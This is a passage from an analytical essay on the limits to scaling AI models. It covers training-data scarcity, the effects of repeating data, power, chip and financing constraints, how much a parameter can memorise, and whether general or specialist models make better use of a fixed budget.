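The 240 tokens per parameter is 40 times 6, and Nesov extrapolates both numbers. Meta measured an optimum of 40 tokens per parameter for its dense Llama 3 model at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Nesov assumes that this ratio holds with a hundred times as much compute. He read the multiple of six from Abnar and colleagues' charts for a model that uses one expert in 32. Their largest budget was a four-millionth of the compute in his 2026 example, and the formula they fitted implies that the multiple shrinks as compute grows. If it shrank to one, the 2026 run would need about 160 trillion tokens, which is still a great deal of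 text because the number of tokens needed depends only on the square root of the tokens-per-parameter ratio.

Nesov estimated that five passes over 40 trillion tokens would provide half of the 400 trillion. The later run would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which he doubted would work well.

If the supply is 300 trillion tokens including repetition, and the right ratio is 240 tokens per active parameter, the best model for that supply has 1.25 trillion active parameters. With the same share of active parameters as Kimi K2, it would have about 40 trillion parameters in total, fourteen times as many as K3. A developer could improve somewhat further by training a still larger model on the same text, so a shortage of text makes each improvement more expensive but doesn't set a maximum size.

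### Repeating the same text

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes over a text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. They described the declining value of repeats with a formula for effective tokens:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R* is a constant fitted to the experiments. The effective total of tokens can never exceed U × (1 + R*), however large R is.

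The formula doesn't allow for repetition making a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 16 passes and found that the loss eventually rises, because the model learns details of its training text that don't apply to other text (overfitting). The simplest version of their formula counts repeated tokens as new but adds a penalty proportional to R × N/U, which grows with model size and shrinks as unique text increases.

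With enough compute, a larger model trained with fewer passes over the data did better than a smaller model trained with more. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by applying three rules to the same budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, training the model that each rule gave, and comparing the models' perplexity, where lower is better.

| Rule | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
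| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

A model can tolerate more repetition when it has more text for its size. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how many passes over the data it takes before repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones. The answer was four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. When every model had the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew with the model, the best number stayed near four.

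One commenter on Nesov's post objected that the 2023 experiments used less than 1 trillion tokens, while Nesov applied their results to 40 trillion or more. A huge collection may already explain the same idea many times in different words, so a second pass might add less than it would for a small one. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives evidence against this, from a mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of model and from language-model experiments. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that the amount of text per parameter matters more than the absolute amount. But their models had at most 2 billion parameters, so the objection remains unanswered for collections of tens of trillions of tokens.

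Repeating training data harms MoE models more than dense ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and MoE models with the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion. The MoE models did better on new text, but repetition began to harm them at about four passes, compared with about eight for the dense models. By 32 passes the dense models did better. The harm depended on total parameters, which suggests that the unused capacity of a sparse model makes memorising easier.

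Repetition began to hurt one of the small MoE models when it had about 1.6 unique tokens per total parameter. Nesov's 2026 run would have about 1.5 if it made five passes over 80 trillion tokens and had the same share of active parameters as K2. Five passes may be too many for a model that sparse, unless its developer takes steps against overfitting. Jha and colleagues found that randomly switching off parts of the model during training (dropout) helps. With strong dropout, MoE models beat dense ones even at 64 passes, although nothing they tried fully matched training on new text.

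### Synthetic text, video and reinforcement learning

Models can generate far more text than people write. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues compare that to all the high-quality text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing. Mixing in human text reduces this loss. Synthetic data works best in subjects where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming.

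Adding images and video would only multiply the raw supply of data on the indexed web by about four, even if every token were as useful as a text token. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and the stock of video at 1,350 trillion. If developers' use of data grows 2.4-fold a year, they would use up the addition in under two years. Text and images do seem compatible as training data, since *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on them together from an early stage improves performance on both.

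Reinforcement learning also produces its own data, since the model learns from its own attempts at problems. Nesov doubted in 2025 that this could replace text. He cited experiments in which trained models did better than the original model when each had a few attempts at a problem, but fell behind somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding many new ones. Those experiments used short runs of 150 to 450 steps, and Moonshot AI has since relied on reinforcement learning for all nine of the temporary versions behind K3. That choice shows that developers found the method worth far more effort than went into the early experiments, though it doesn't show how much new ability the method creates.

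Reinforcement learning in one subject can also make a model's answers lose their variety. This happened when *K2-Horizon* applied its mathematics recipe to the smallest model. Alternating between mathematics and coding solved the problem, although one result from such a small model is weak evidence about the largest ones.

### One larger model or several trained on the same text

If text is scarce and compute is plentiful, a developer could also train several models on the same text and combine their predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training one larger model, using only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute.

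With the usual settings, enlarging the model soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters was worse than one with 600 million. The cause was overfitting. Kim and colleagues reduced it by strengthening weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero throughout training. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the standard one. Larger models then did better at every size tested, following

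L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. The formula implies that a single model of any size, trained on this text in this way, can't get below a loss of 3.43.

As the alternative, the researchers trained several models of 300 million parameters each on the same 200 million tokens, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the text. They combined these models into an ensemble, which predicts a token by averaging the logarithms of the models' probabilities. An ensemble of three, with 900 million parameters in total, beat 3.43, the limit that a single model could only approach.

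| Training on 200 million tokens | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Best possible with the usual settings | 3.75 |
| One model of 300 million, strong weight decay | 3.57 |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
| Eight models of 300 million, averaged | 3.32 |
| One model of 300 million, distilled from the eight | 3.36 |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

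This is probably because a text contains many overlapping clues and a single model tends to rely on only some of them, while models with different starting points pick up different ones. The models in an ensemble still have to be large enough. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models never reached 3.43, even when extrapolated to infinitely many models. The researchers estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combined result. The advantage looked similar in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

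An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had the eight models generate text, then trained a new model from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original human text. The new model kept 83 per cent of the improvement at an eighth of the size. Even a single 300-million-parameter model, used in the same way, produced a better model of the same size. With the human text mixed in, the loss of variety that worries critics of synthetic data didn't spoil the result.

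This is the clearest evidence that several models can beat one larger model when text is limited, but it doesn't support using specialists. Each model learned from all of the text, and none specialized in a subject. Distilling them into a single general model kept most of the benefit. The experiments were also far from current practice. The largest had one token of text for every seven parameters, while Kimi K2 had about 15 tokens for every parameter.

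### Why specialists run short first

If the size of each model were capped, ten specialists could hold more parameters in total than one model, but the extra parameters would be useful only if there were enough text to train them. Under the compute-optimal rule, a dense model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. Ten specialists of that size would need about 200 trillion, and the text for each would have to be mostly about its own subject.

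Few subjects have nearly that much text. Lovelace and colleagues note that collections for a single domain are often orders of magnitude smaller than the available compute could use. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English among the areas with acute shortages. For example, Kim and colleagues used a collection of mathematical web text with 73 billion tokens, enough by the same rule for a model of 3.7 billion parameters, or about 15 billion with four passes. A specialist trained only on that collection would run out of text long before it reached any likely cap on size.

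Repeating training data doesn't help every subject equally. When Chai and Xiong trained small models on one source at a time, 16 passes over computer code left the loss well above its lowest point, while books showed no such rise. More predictable text could be repeated fewer times before the loss rose, which is a disadvantage for a model that specializes in code.

Training a general model on a mixture of text also seems to reduce the harm from repeating scarce data, though not for every subject. Jha and colleagues repeated academic papers up to 32 times, either alone or alongside web text that the model saw only once. The smaller the share of academic papers in the mixture, the less the repetition harmed the model's predictions of other academic text. Mixing did not reduce the harm when they repeated computer code instead. They suggest that academic writing benefits because it resembles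 web text more closely than code does.

### Private data

Hospitals, banks and law firms hold records that no public web crawl contains. As public text runs short, those records become more valuable, and their owners may be unable or unwilling to share them with developers of general models. A hospital could then train a medical model on text that OpenAI and Moonshot AI cannot get.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, most of which search engines cannot access. They doubt that any developer could use all of this text in one training run, because rival companies control it and training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy. They also expect social media text to be of lower quality than ordinary web pages. Even using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

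These obstacles favour separate models, since no single developer can collect all the data, but not training each one from scratch. A hospital's records may be unique, but they contain too little text to teach a model language, arithmetic and general science, so the hospital would do better to start from a general model. It could train a copy further on its records or let the model look them up when needed.

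A small amount of private text can be enough to improve an existing model. Kim and colleagues trained a general 3-billion-parameter model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. By repeating the text and averaging eight copies of the model, they scored 40.6 per cent on mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for ordinary further training on the full 73 billion tokens. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model did better after many passes over as few as 200 worked solutions than after one pass over a larger set, with the same number of training steps.

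A split caused by private data would also divide models more by who owns the data than by subject. Two hospitals that can't share records would end up with two medical models, even if one model trained on both sets of records would be better than either.

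## Energy, chips and money for the largest training runs

A developer with enough text still has to pay for the computation. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, the chips needed about 27 megawatts, roughly what 23,000 American households use, according to Epoch AI. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, if chips hadn't improved, a run three years later would have needed as much power as a large power station produces.

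### Two estimates for 2030

In the same 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 5,000 times the compute behind Llama 3.1, but the power wouldn't have to grow as much. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic to double that again, and runs to last three times as long:

5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208, and 208 × 27 megawatts ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

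It then estimated how much power and how many chips one developer could get for a single run. It counted chips in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed.

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
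| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Electricity is fairly cheap compared with the chips that use it. In 2024, building and running gas power stations for a cluster of H100s would have added about 20 per cent to the hardware cost, and Epoch AI expected power to cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips by 2030. The grid is a bigger problem, because a new transmission line takes about ten years and the average wait to connect a new power station had reached five years.

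Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates current trends to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That is half the earlier figure and about a thousand times the compute of the largest models of 2025. The report estimates that the cluster would cost about $200 billion and need about 10 gigawatts, more power than the earlier estimate despite the lower compute.

The length of the runs probably explains most of that difference. The 2025 report suggests that runs may stop getting longer. Without the threefold increase in length, the 2024 calculation gives 17 gigawatts for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or a little over 8 gigawatts for half that compute.

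### What the compute buys in parameters

For dense models, the compute-optimal rule N ≈ √(C/120) converts these estimates into model sizes. For an MoE model, the simplest assumption is that a developer enlarges Kimi K2 while keeping 3.1 per cent of the parameters active and about 15 training tokens per total parameter.

| Training compute | Dense model | MoE, total parameters | MoE, active parameters |
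| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 13 trillion | 84 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 20 trillion | 130 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 29 trillion | 190 trillion | 5.9 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 41 trillion | 270 trillion | 8.4 trillion |

The MoE total is about 6.5 times the dense size, the same ratio as in K2. Even the smallest model in the table has more than four times as many parameters as Kimi K3, so power and chips seem unlikely to stop growth near present sizes.

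Developers would run short of text sooner. The largest dense model in the table needs about 820 trillion tokens and the largest MoE model about 4,000 trillion, but the central estimate of the supply was 300 trillion. A developer with that much compute and only 300 trillion tokens would have enough compute to use about 110 trillion parameters for every token. The shortage of text would therefore be a reason to train a larger or less sparse model than the table shows.

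### The build-out of 2026

The largest data centre in November 2026 was at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, built by Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which estimates them partly from satellite images of cooling equipment. New Carlisle had passed the lower end of the 2024 range for a single campus four years early.

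Colossus 2 has more computing power than New Carlisle but uses less electricity. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July. If that many chips ran for three months at 40 per cent of their full 8-bit speed, they would do about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train a compute-optimal dense model with 7.5 trillion parameters. But several companies share the site, and much of the work at such sites is serving existing models.

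According to the 2024 estimate, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Even if this slowed to every 13 months, one site would still reach 20 million by the end of 2030. Electricity may be harder to find. The largest site's electrical capacity doubled every ten months from mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but the largest site now planned is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Growth from New Carlisle's present capacity to that level would mean doubling about every 16 months, although companies may yet announce larger sites.

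Colossus 2 also shows how companies get power when the local grid falls short. The Memphis network couldn't supply enough, according to 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*. xAI bought a mothballed power station across the state line in Mississippi, ordered another from abroad and installed seven gas turbines of 35 megawatts each. Musk said early in 2026 that the site would draw 1.5 gigawatts by April. Epoch AI's November estimate is well below that, even with a generous allowance for cooling.

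OpenAI says it has secured 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that the company paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway. *AI in 2030* projects that one training run will need 10 gigawatts, but OpenAI has to divide its capacity among many sites and uses.

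Chip supply has grown faster than the 2024 estimate required. That estimate assumed one developer could get about a fifth of the world's chips, so a run needing 20 million H100 equivalents would require 100 million worldwide. The industry had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) puts growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. At that rate the total would pass 100 million in 2027, and even at 1.4-fold a year it would do so by late 2030. The memory shortage could slow production, but only a drastic slowdown would keep the total below 100 million.

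A single run can also grow by taking a larger share of the chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that each of the largest runs used only about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity. This growth is temporary, however. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers hold most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as total chip production.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 ranged from $600 billion to $700 billion, according to Quartz (2026). In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending by those four and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would make them increasingly dependent on borrowing or savings.

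People disagree about whether this will stop the build-out soon. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, and reports an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. At that price, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion, two and a half times the figure in *AI in 2030*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both could be right, because investors may be willing to pay for the next data centre but not to pay ten times as much for the one after it.

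### What happens when spending stops rising

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* also calculates how fast compute would grow if budgets levelled off, by comparing the largest training systems two years apart.

| Year | System | Speed at 16 bits (FLOP per second) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
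| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.4-fold a year, and most of the rest comes from developers spending more. The 2028 system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On the same trend, the 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful by then.

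If spending stops at $140 billion, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Since the optimal size of a dense model grows with the square root of compute, its yearly growth falls from

√3.55 ≈ 1.88-fold to √1.4 ≈ 1.18-fold

The optimal model size, which had been doubling about every 13 months, would now take about four years to double. Another 2,000-fold rise in training speed, like the one from 2022 to 2028, would take about 22 years.

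Several readers thought this was too pessimistic. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov replied that a 60 per cent cut in cost would save less than three of the 22 years, because prices can fall that way only once. If the cut came before 2029, the slowdown afterwards would look even sharper.

Another commenter based his estimate on chip production instead of budgets. He assumed that annual production of AI chips, measured by area, would grow 1.3-fold a year and their speed per unit of area 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56-fold annual growth in compute. Nesov accepted that spending might also rise by about a tenth each year in the long run. Combined with a 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware, that gives almost the same growth rate and moves the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045. Both men were extrapolating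 twenty years ahead.

A third objection, in the opposite direction, is that hardware may no longer improve 1.4-fold a year if spending on chips levels off, because chipmakers pay for research out of sales. Nesov thought any such effect would take years to appear, partly because research funded by the present boom hasn't yet reached the market.

Judging by the data centres now under construction, his 2028 system may come a little late. He roughly estimates that $140 billion of hardware needs about 5 gigawatts of power and another $60 billion for buildings and other infrastructure. In the discussion, he already thought a 2-gigawatt site was more likely in 2028, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. Microsoft's Wisconsin site fits that guess well, though a developer could reach 5 gigawatts sooner by combining sites.

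### Longer runs and longer waits

Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This can't continue for long, because chips and methods go out of date during a long run. Epoch AI puts progress in training methods at 3-fold a year and in hardware at 1.35-fold, or about 4.05-fold together. If a model has to be ready on a fixed date, a run that lasts L years must start L years earlier, with correspondingly worse technology. Its useful compute is proportional to

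L / 4.05^L, which is highest at L = 1 / ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend since 2020 continued, runs would reach this length around May 2027. But *AI in 2030* cites reports that the largest runs had settled at about two months. If so, developers could still get about four times as much compute by running for longer, enough to double the size of a dense model.

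The limit depends on how fast technology improves. If training methods improved only 2-fold a year, the best run length would be 12 months by the same calculation. A slowdown in research would therefore allow longer runs, which would make up for some of the lost growth.

Bigger projects take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the main obstacle and the delay it causes change with the amount a developer invests in computing.

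| Investment | Main obstacle | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power station | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. Epoch AI expects investors to wait to see what one generation of data centres earns before paying for a much larger one, so longer lead times would delay each later generation. OpenAI's computing hardware was worth more than $15 billion in 2025, and its value was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 to account for the longer lead times.

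Evidence from 2026 makes the delay look somewhat smaller. *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. In *Meta begins construction of $10 billion Indiana data center*, Reuters reporter Katie Paul describes a 1-gigawatt project that Meta started in February 2026 and expects to open about two years later. Developers have also signed contracts for new capacity before knowing how much the last round would earn. The wait for a new chip factory is harder to shorten, and it would matter most at the scale of Nesov's 2030 system.

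### The physical limit on energy use

Physics does set a minimum energy for ordinary computing, but present chips are a long way from it. Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, and the circuit keeps no record of which.

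Real transistors need much more energy than this to work reliably. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* how much more energy-efficient CMOS, the standard chipmaking technology, could become. They assumed that each switch of a transistor uses at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and that one 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. After adding the energy lost in wires and through leakage, they estimated a limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

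Landauer's bound is much further away. If each operation erased 30 bits using the minimum energy, a joule would power about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 2,500 times the CMOS limit and 500,000 times what chips achieved in 2023. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use even less energy, but it would need very different chips, so Ho and colleagues left it out.

*AI in 2030* uses a more cautious figure from the same work and expects room for at least a 50-fold improvement. At the average rate from 2010 to 2024, about 1.28-fold a year, chips would take 16 years to become 50 times as efficient and 21 years to become 200 times as efficient. With 200 times the compute for the same power, the 41-trillion-parameter dense model would grow to about 580 trillion parameters. Training it would take 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, within the range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP that Epoch AI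 gave in 2024 for the latency wall. Even chips at the CMOS limit wouldn't set a maximum model size, because a developer could still buy more chips and electricity.

People have predicted nearer hardware limits before. In 2023, Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* considered a scenario in which slow memory allowed compute to grow only threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 arrived in 2040. By Nesov's estimates, the largest training runs had grown about 15-fold by 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

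### One budget for one model or ten

Shortages of power, chips and money make each increase in model size slower or more expensive, but separate specialist models need all three as well. A developer with enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP of training, for example, could train one dense general model or divide the compute equally among ten specialists.

| | One general model | Each of ten specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
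| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Parameters | 41 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Training tokens | 820 trillion | 260 trillion |
| Tokens on its own subject | 82 trillion per subject | 260 trillion |

The specialists have 130 trillion parameters between them, but a specialist answering a question can use only its own 13 trillion. If training on one subject didn't help with any other, the specialists would still outperform the general model. The general model would have about 4 trillion parameters and 82 trillion training tokens for each subject, and a specialist would have more than three times as much of both.

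If a token from another subject is worth about a quarter as much as a token from the subject itself, the specialist's advantage in text disappears. The general model's other roughly 740 trillion tokens then count as another 180 trillion, which brings it level with the specialist's 260 trillion. Its parameters also become more useful, because subjects can share them. Which option is better therefore depends on how much subjects help one another, not on the size of the budget. Few subjects have 260 trillion tokens of text anyway.

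A limit on power at each site gives specialist systems little advantage, because a single training run could be spread over several sites. Epoch AI expected links between data centres to be fast enough by 2030 for a run of this kind to use between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Saving compute on serving is a better reason to split a fixed budget among specialists. Each specialist in the example does less than a third of the general model's arithmetic per token, and *AI in 2030* estimates that serving takes 60 to 80 per cent of developers' compute. However, a general model can make the same kind of saving with an MoE design, so specialists have this advantage mainly over a dense general model.

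A fixed budget favours a specialist model most clearly when the buyer needs only one subject. A drug company that wants help with chemistry can spend the whole budget on a chemistry model instead of paying for nine other models too. It would include law or history in the training text only if they improved the model's chemistry.

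## General and specialist models compared

Training one model on many subjects has two opposite effects: transfer, where learning one subject helps with another, and interference, where subjects compete for a limited number of parameters.

The clearest examples of transfer involve computer code. In 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code in the training data. Adding code raised scores for natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2 per cent and for world knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. That year, DeepSeek built a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by training a coding model further, having found that this worked better than starting from a general model. A specialist can therefore also benefit from transfer if its developer trains it on other subjects first.

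Interference is harder to measure because a shortage of training text produces much the same results. If a general model and a medical model train on the same number of tokens, the general one gets less medical text and may do worse for that reason alone. Longer training can fix that, so a cap on model size is an argument for specialists only if the general model does worse because it has too few parameters.

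### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of people who don't exist. Software picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so a model could get them right only by storing them. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, the information in one biography, apart from the name, is

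log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits

After training on each fact about 1,000 times in varied wording, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth and width. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had learned more than the exact wording.

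Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured raw memorisation instead. They trained small models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The amount a model has memorised is the number of bits it takes to write out the training data without the model, minus the number it takes with the model's help:

memorised bits = H(X) − H(X | model)

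As the researchers added data, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the number depends heavily on what the model has to store.

| What the model stores | Source | Bits per parameter | Total for 1 trillion parameters |
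| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random strings | Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes |
| Facts repeated 1,000 times | Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Facts repeated 100 times | Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 | 125 gigabytes |
| Random labels | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes |
| Facts, with parameters rounded to 4 bits after training | Allen-Zhu and Li | 0.7 | 88 gigabytes |

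At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could store about 43 billion of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the model would have room for more than 140 times that amount. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in Morris and colleagues' main table of capacity measurements had 6.9 million parameters.

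Sparsity and rounding reduce the total, but not by enough to matter here. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, an MoE model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than a dense model of the same total size, although it used just 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time. Applying both that penalty and the 4-bit figure to Kimi K3 gives

2.8 trillion × 0.7 / 1.3 ≈ 1.5 trillion bits

That figure is still about 100 times the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. The figure is probably too low, because Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, whereas the experiment rounded weights only after training.

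A model can still be useful after it runs out of capacity to memorise. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise details until they reach that limit, then start to replace them with patterns that apply more widely. Kimi K2 must have reached it early in its training, because at 3.6 bits per parameter it has room for only about a quarter of a bit for each of its 15.5 trillion training tokens.

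### Obscure facts run short of room first

Reasoning and factual recall respond differently to size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted the score better than active parameter count.

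On reasoning tests, small models have caught up with much larger ones from a few years earlier. By one estimate that Li cites, the model size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months. If factual recall had improved at the same rate, scores on Li's questions would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month at a constant model size. The measured rise was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Better training can apparently fit more reasoning into the same number of parameters, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to store a fact such as a founding date.

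The same figures give a rough estimate of how much extra size improves factual accuracy. A tenfold reduction in the size needed would take 11.6 months at that rate, and 11.6 × 1.29 is 15. A model ten times as large should therefore answer about another 15 per cent of all the questions correctly. Larger models would still have plenty of facts to learn, since even one with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably identify the work of computer scientists with between 10 and 50 citations.

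This gives specialists their best case under a cap. Suppose that no model can exceed N parameters, that language and reasoning take up S of them, and that k subjects share the rest equally. The room for facts about one subject is then

(N − S)/k in a general model, and N − S in a specialist

If N is 1 trillion, S is 200 billion (an invented figure) and there are ten subjects, the general model has 80 billion parameters for each subject and a specialist has 800 billion. At 2 bits per parameter, the general model's 80 billion would hold eleven times as much as Wikipedia and all the textbooks combined. The specialist's extra parameters would help only with facts well beyond those, where by Li's trend they might add about 15 points.

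Even that is optimistic, because facts that few people know are also rare in training text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as much information per parameter when they trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. A search tool or an Engram table could supply many of the same facts without ten separate models.

Different kinds of text can also compete for a model's parameters because of how it is trained, largely regardless of how many parameters it has. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk text. When each useful fact was repeated 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify Wikipedia, cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold. The marker added no capacity, so most of the damage must have come from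 how training used the parameters. Training a separate specialist would also remove the junk, but labelling the text is much cheaper.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg described in March 2023, is the best-known specialist large language model trained from scratch. It had 50 billion parameters, and just over half of its training text was financial. It beat open general models with up to 176 billion parameters on Bloomberg's financial tests.

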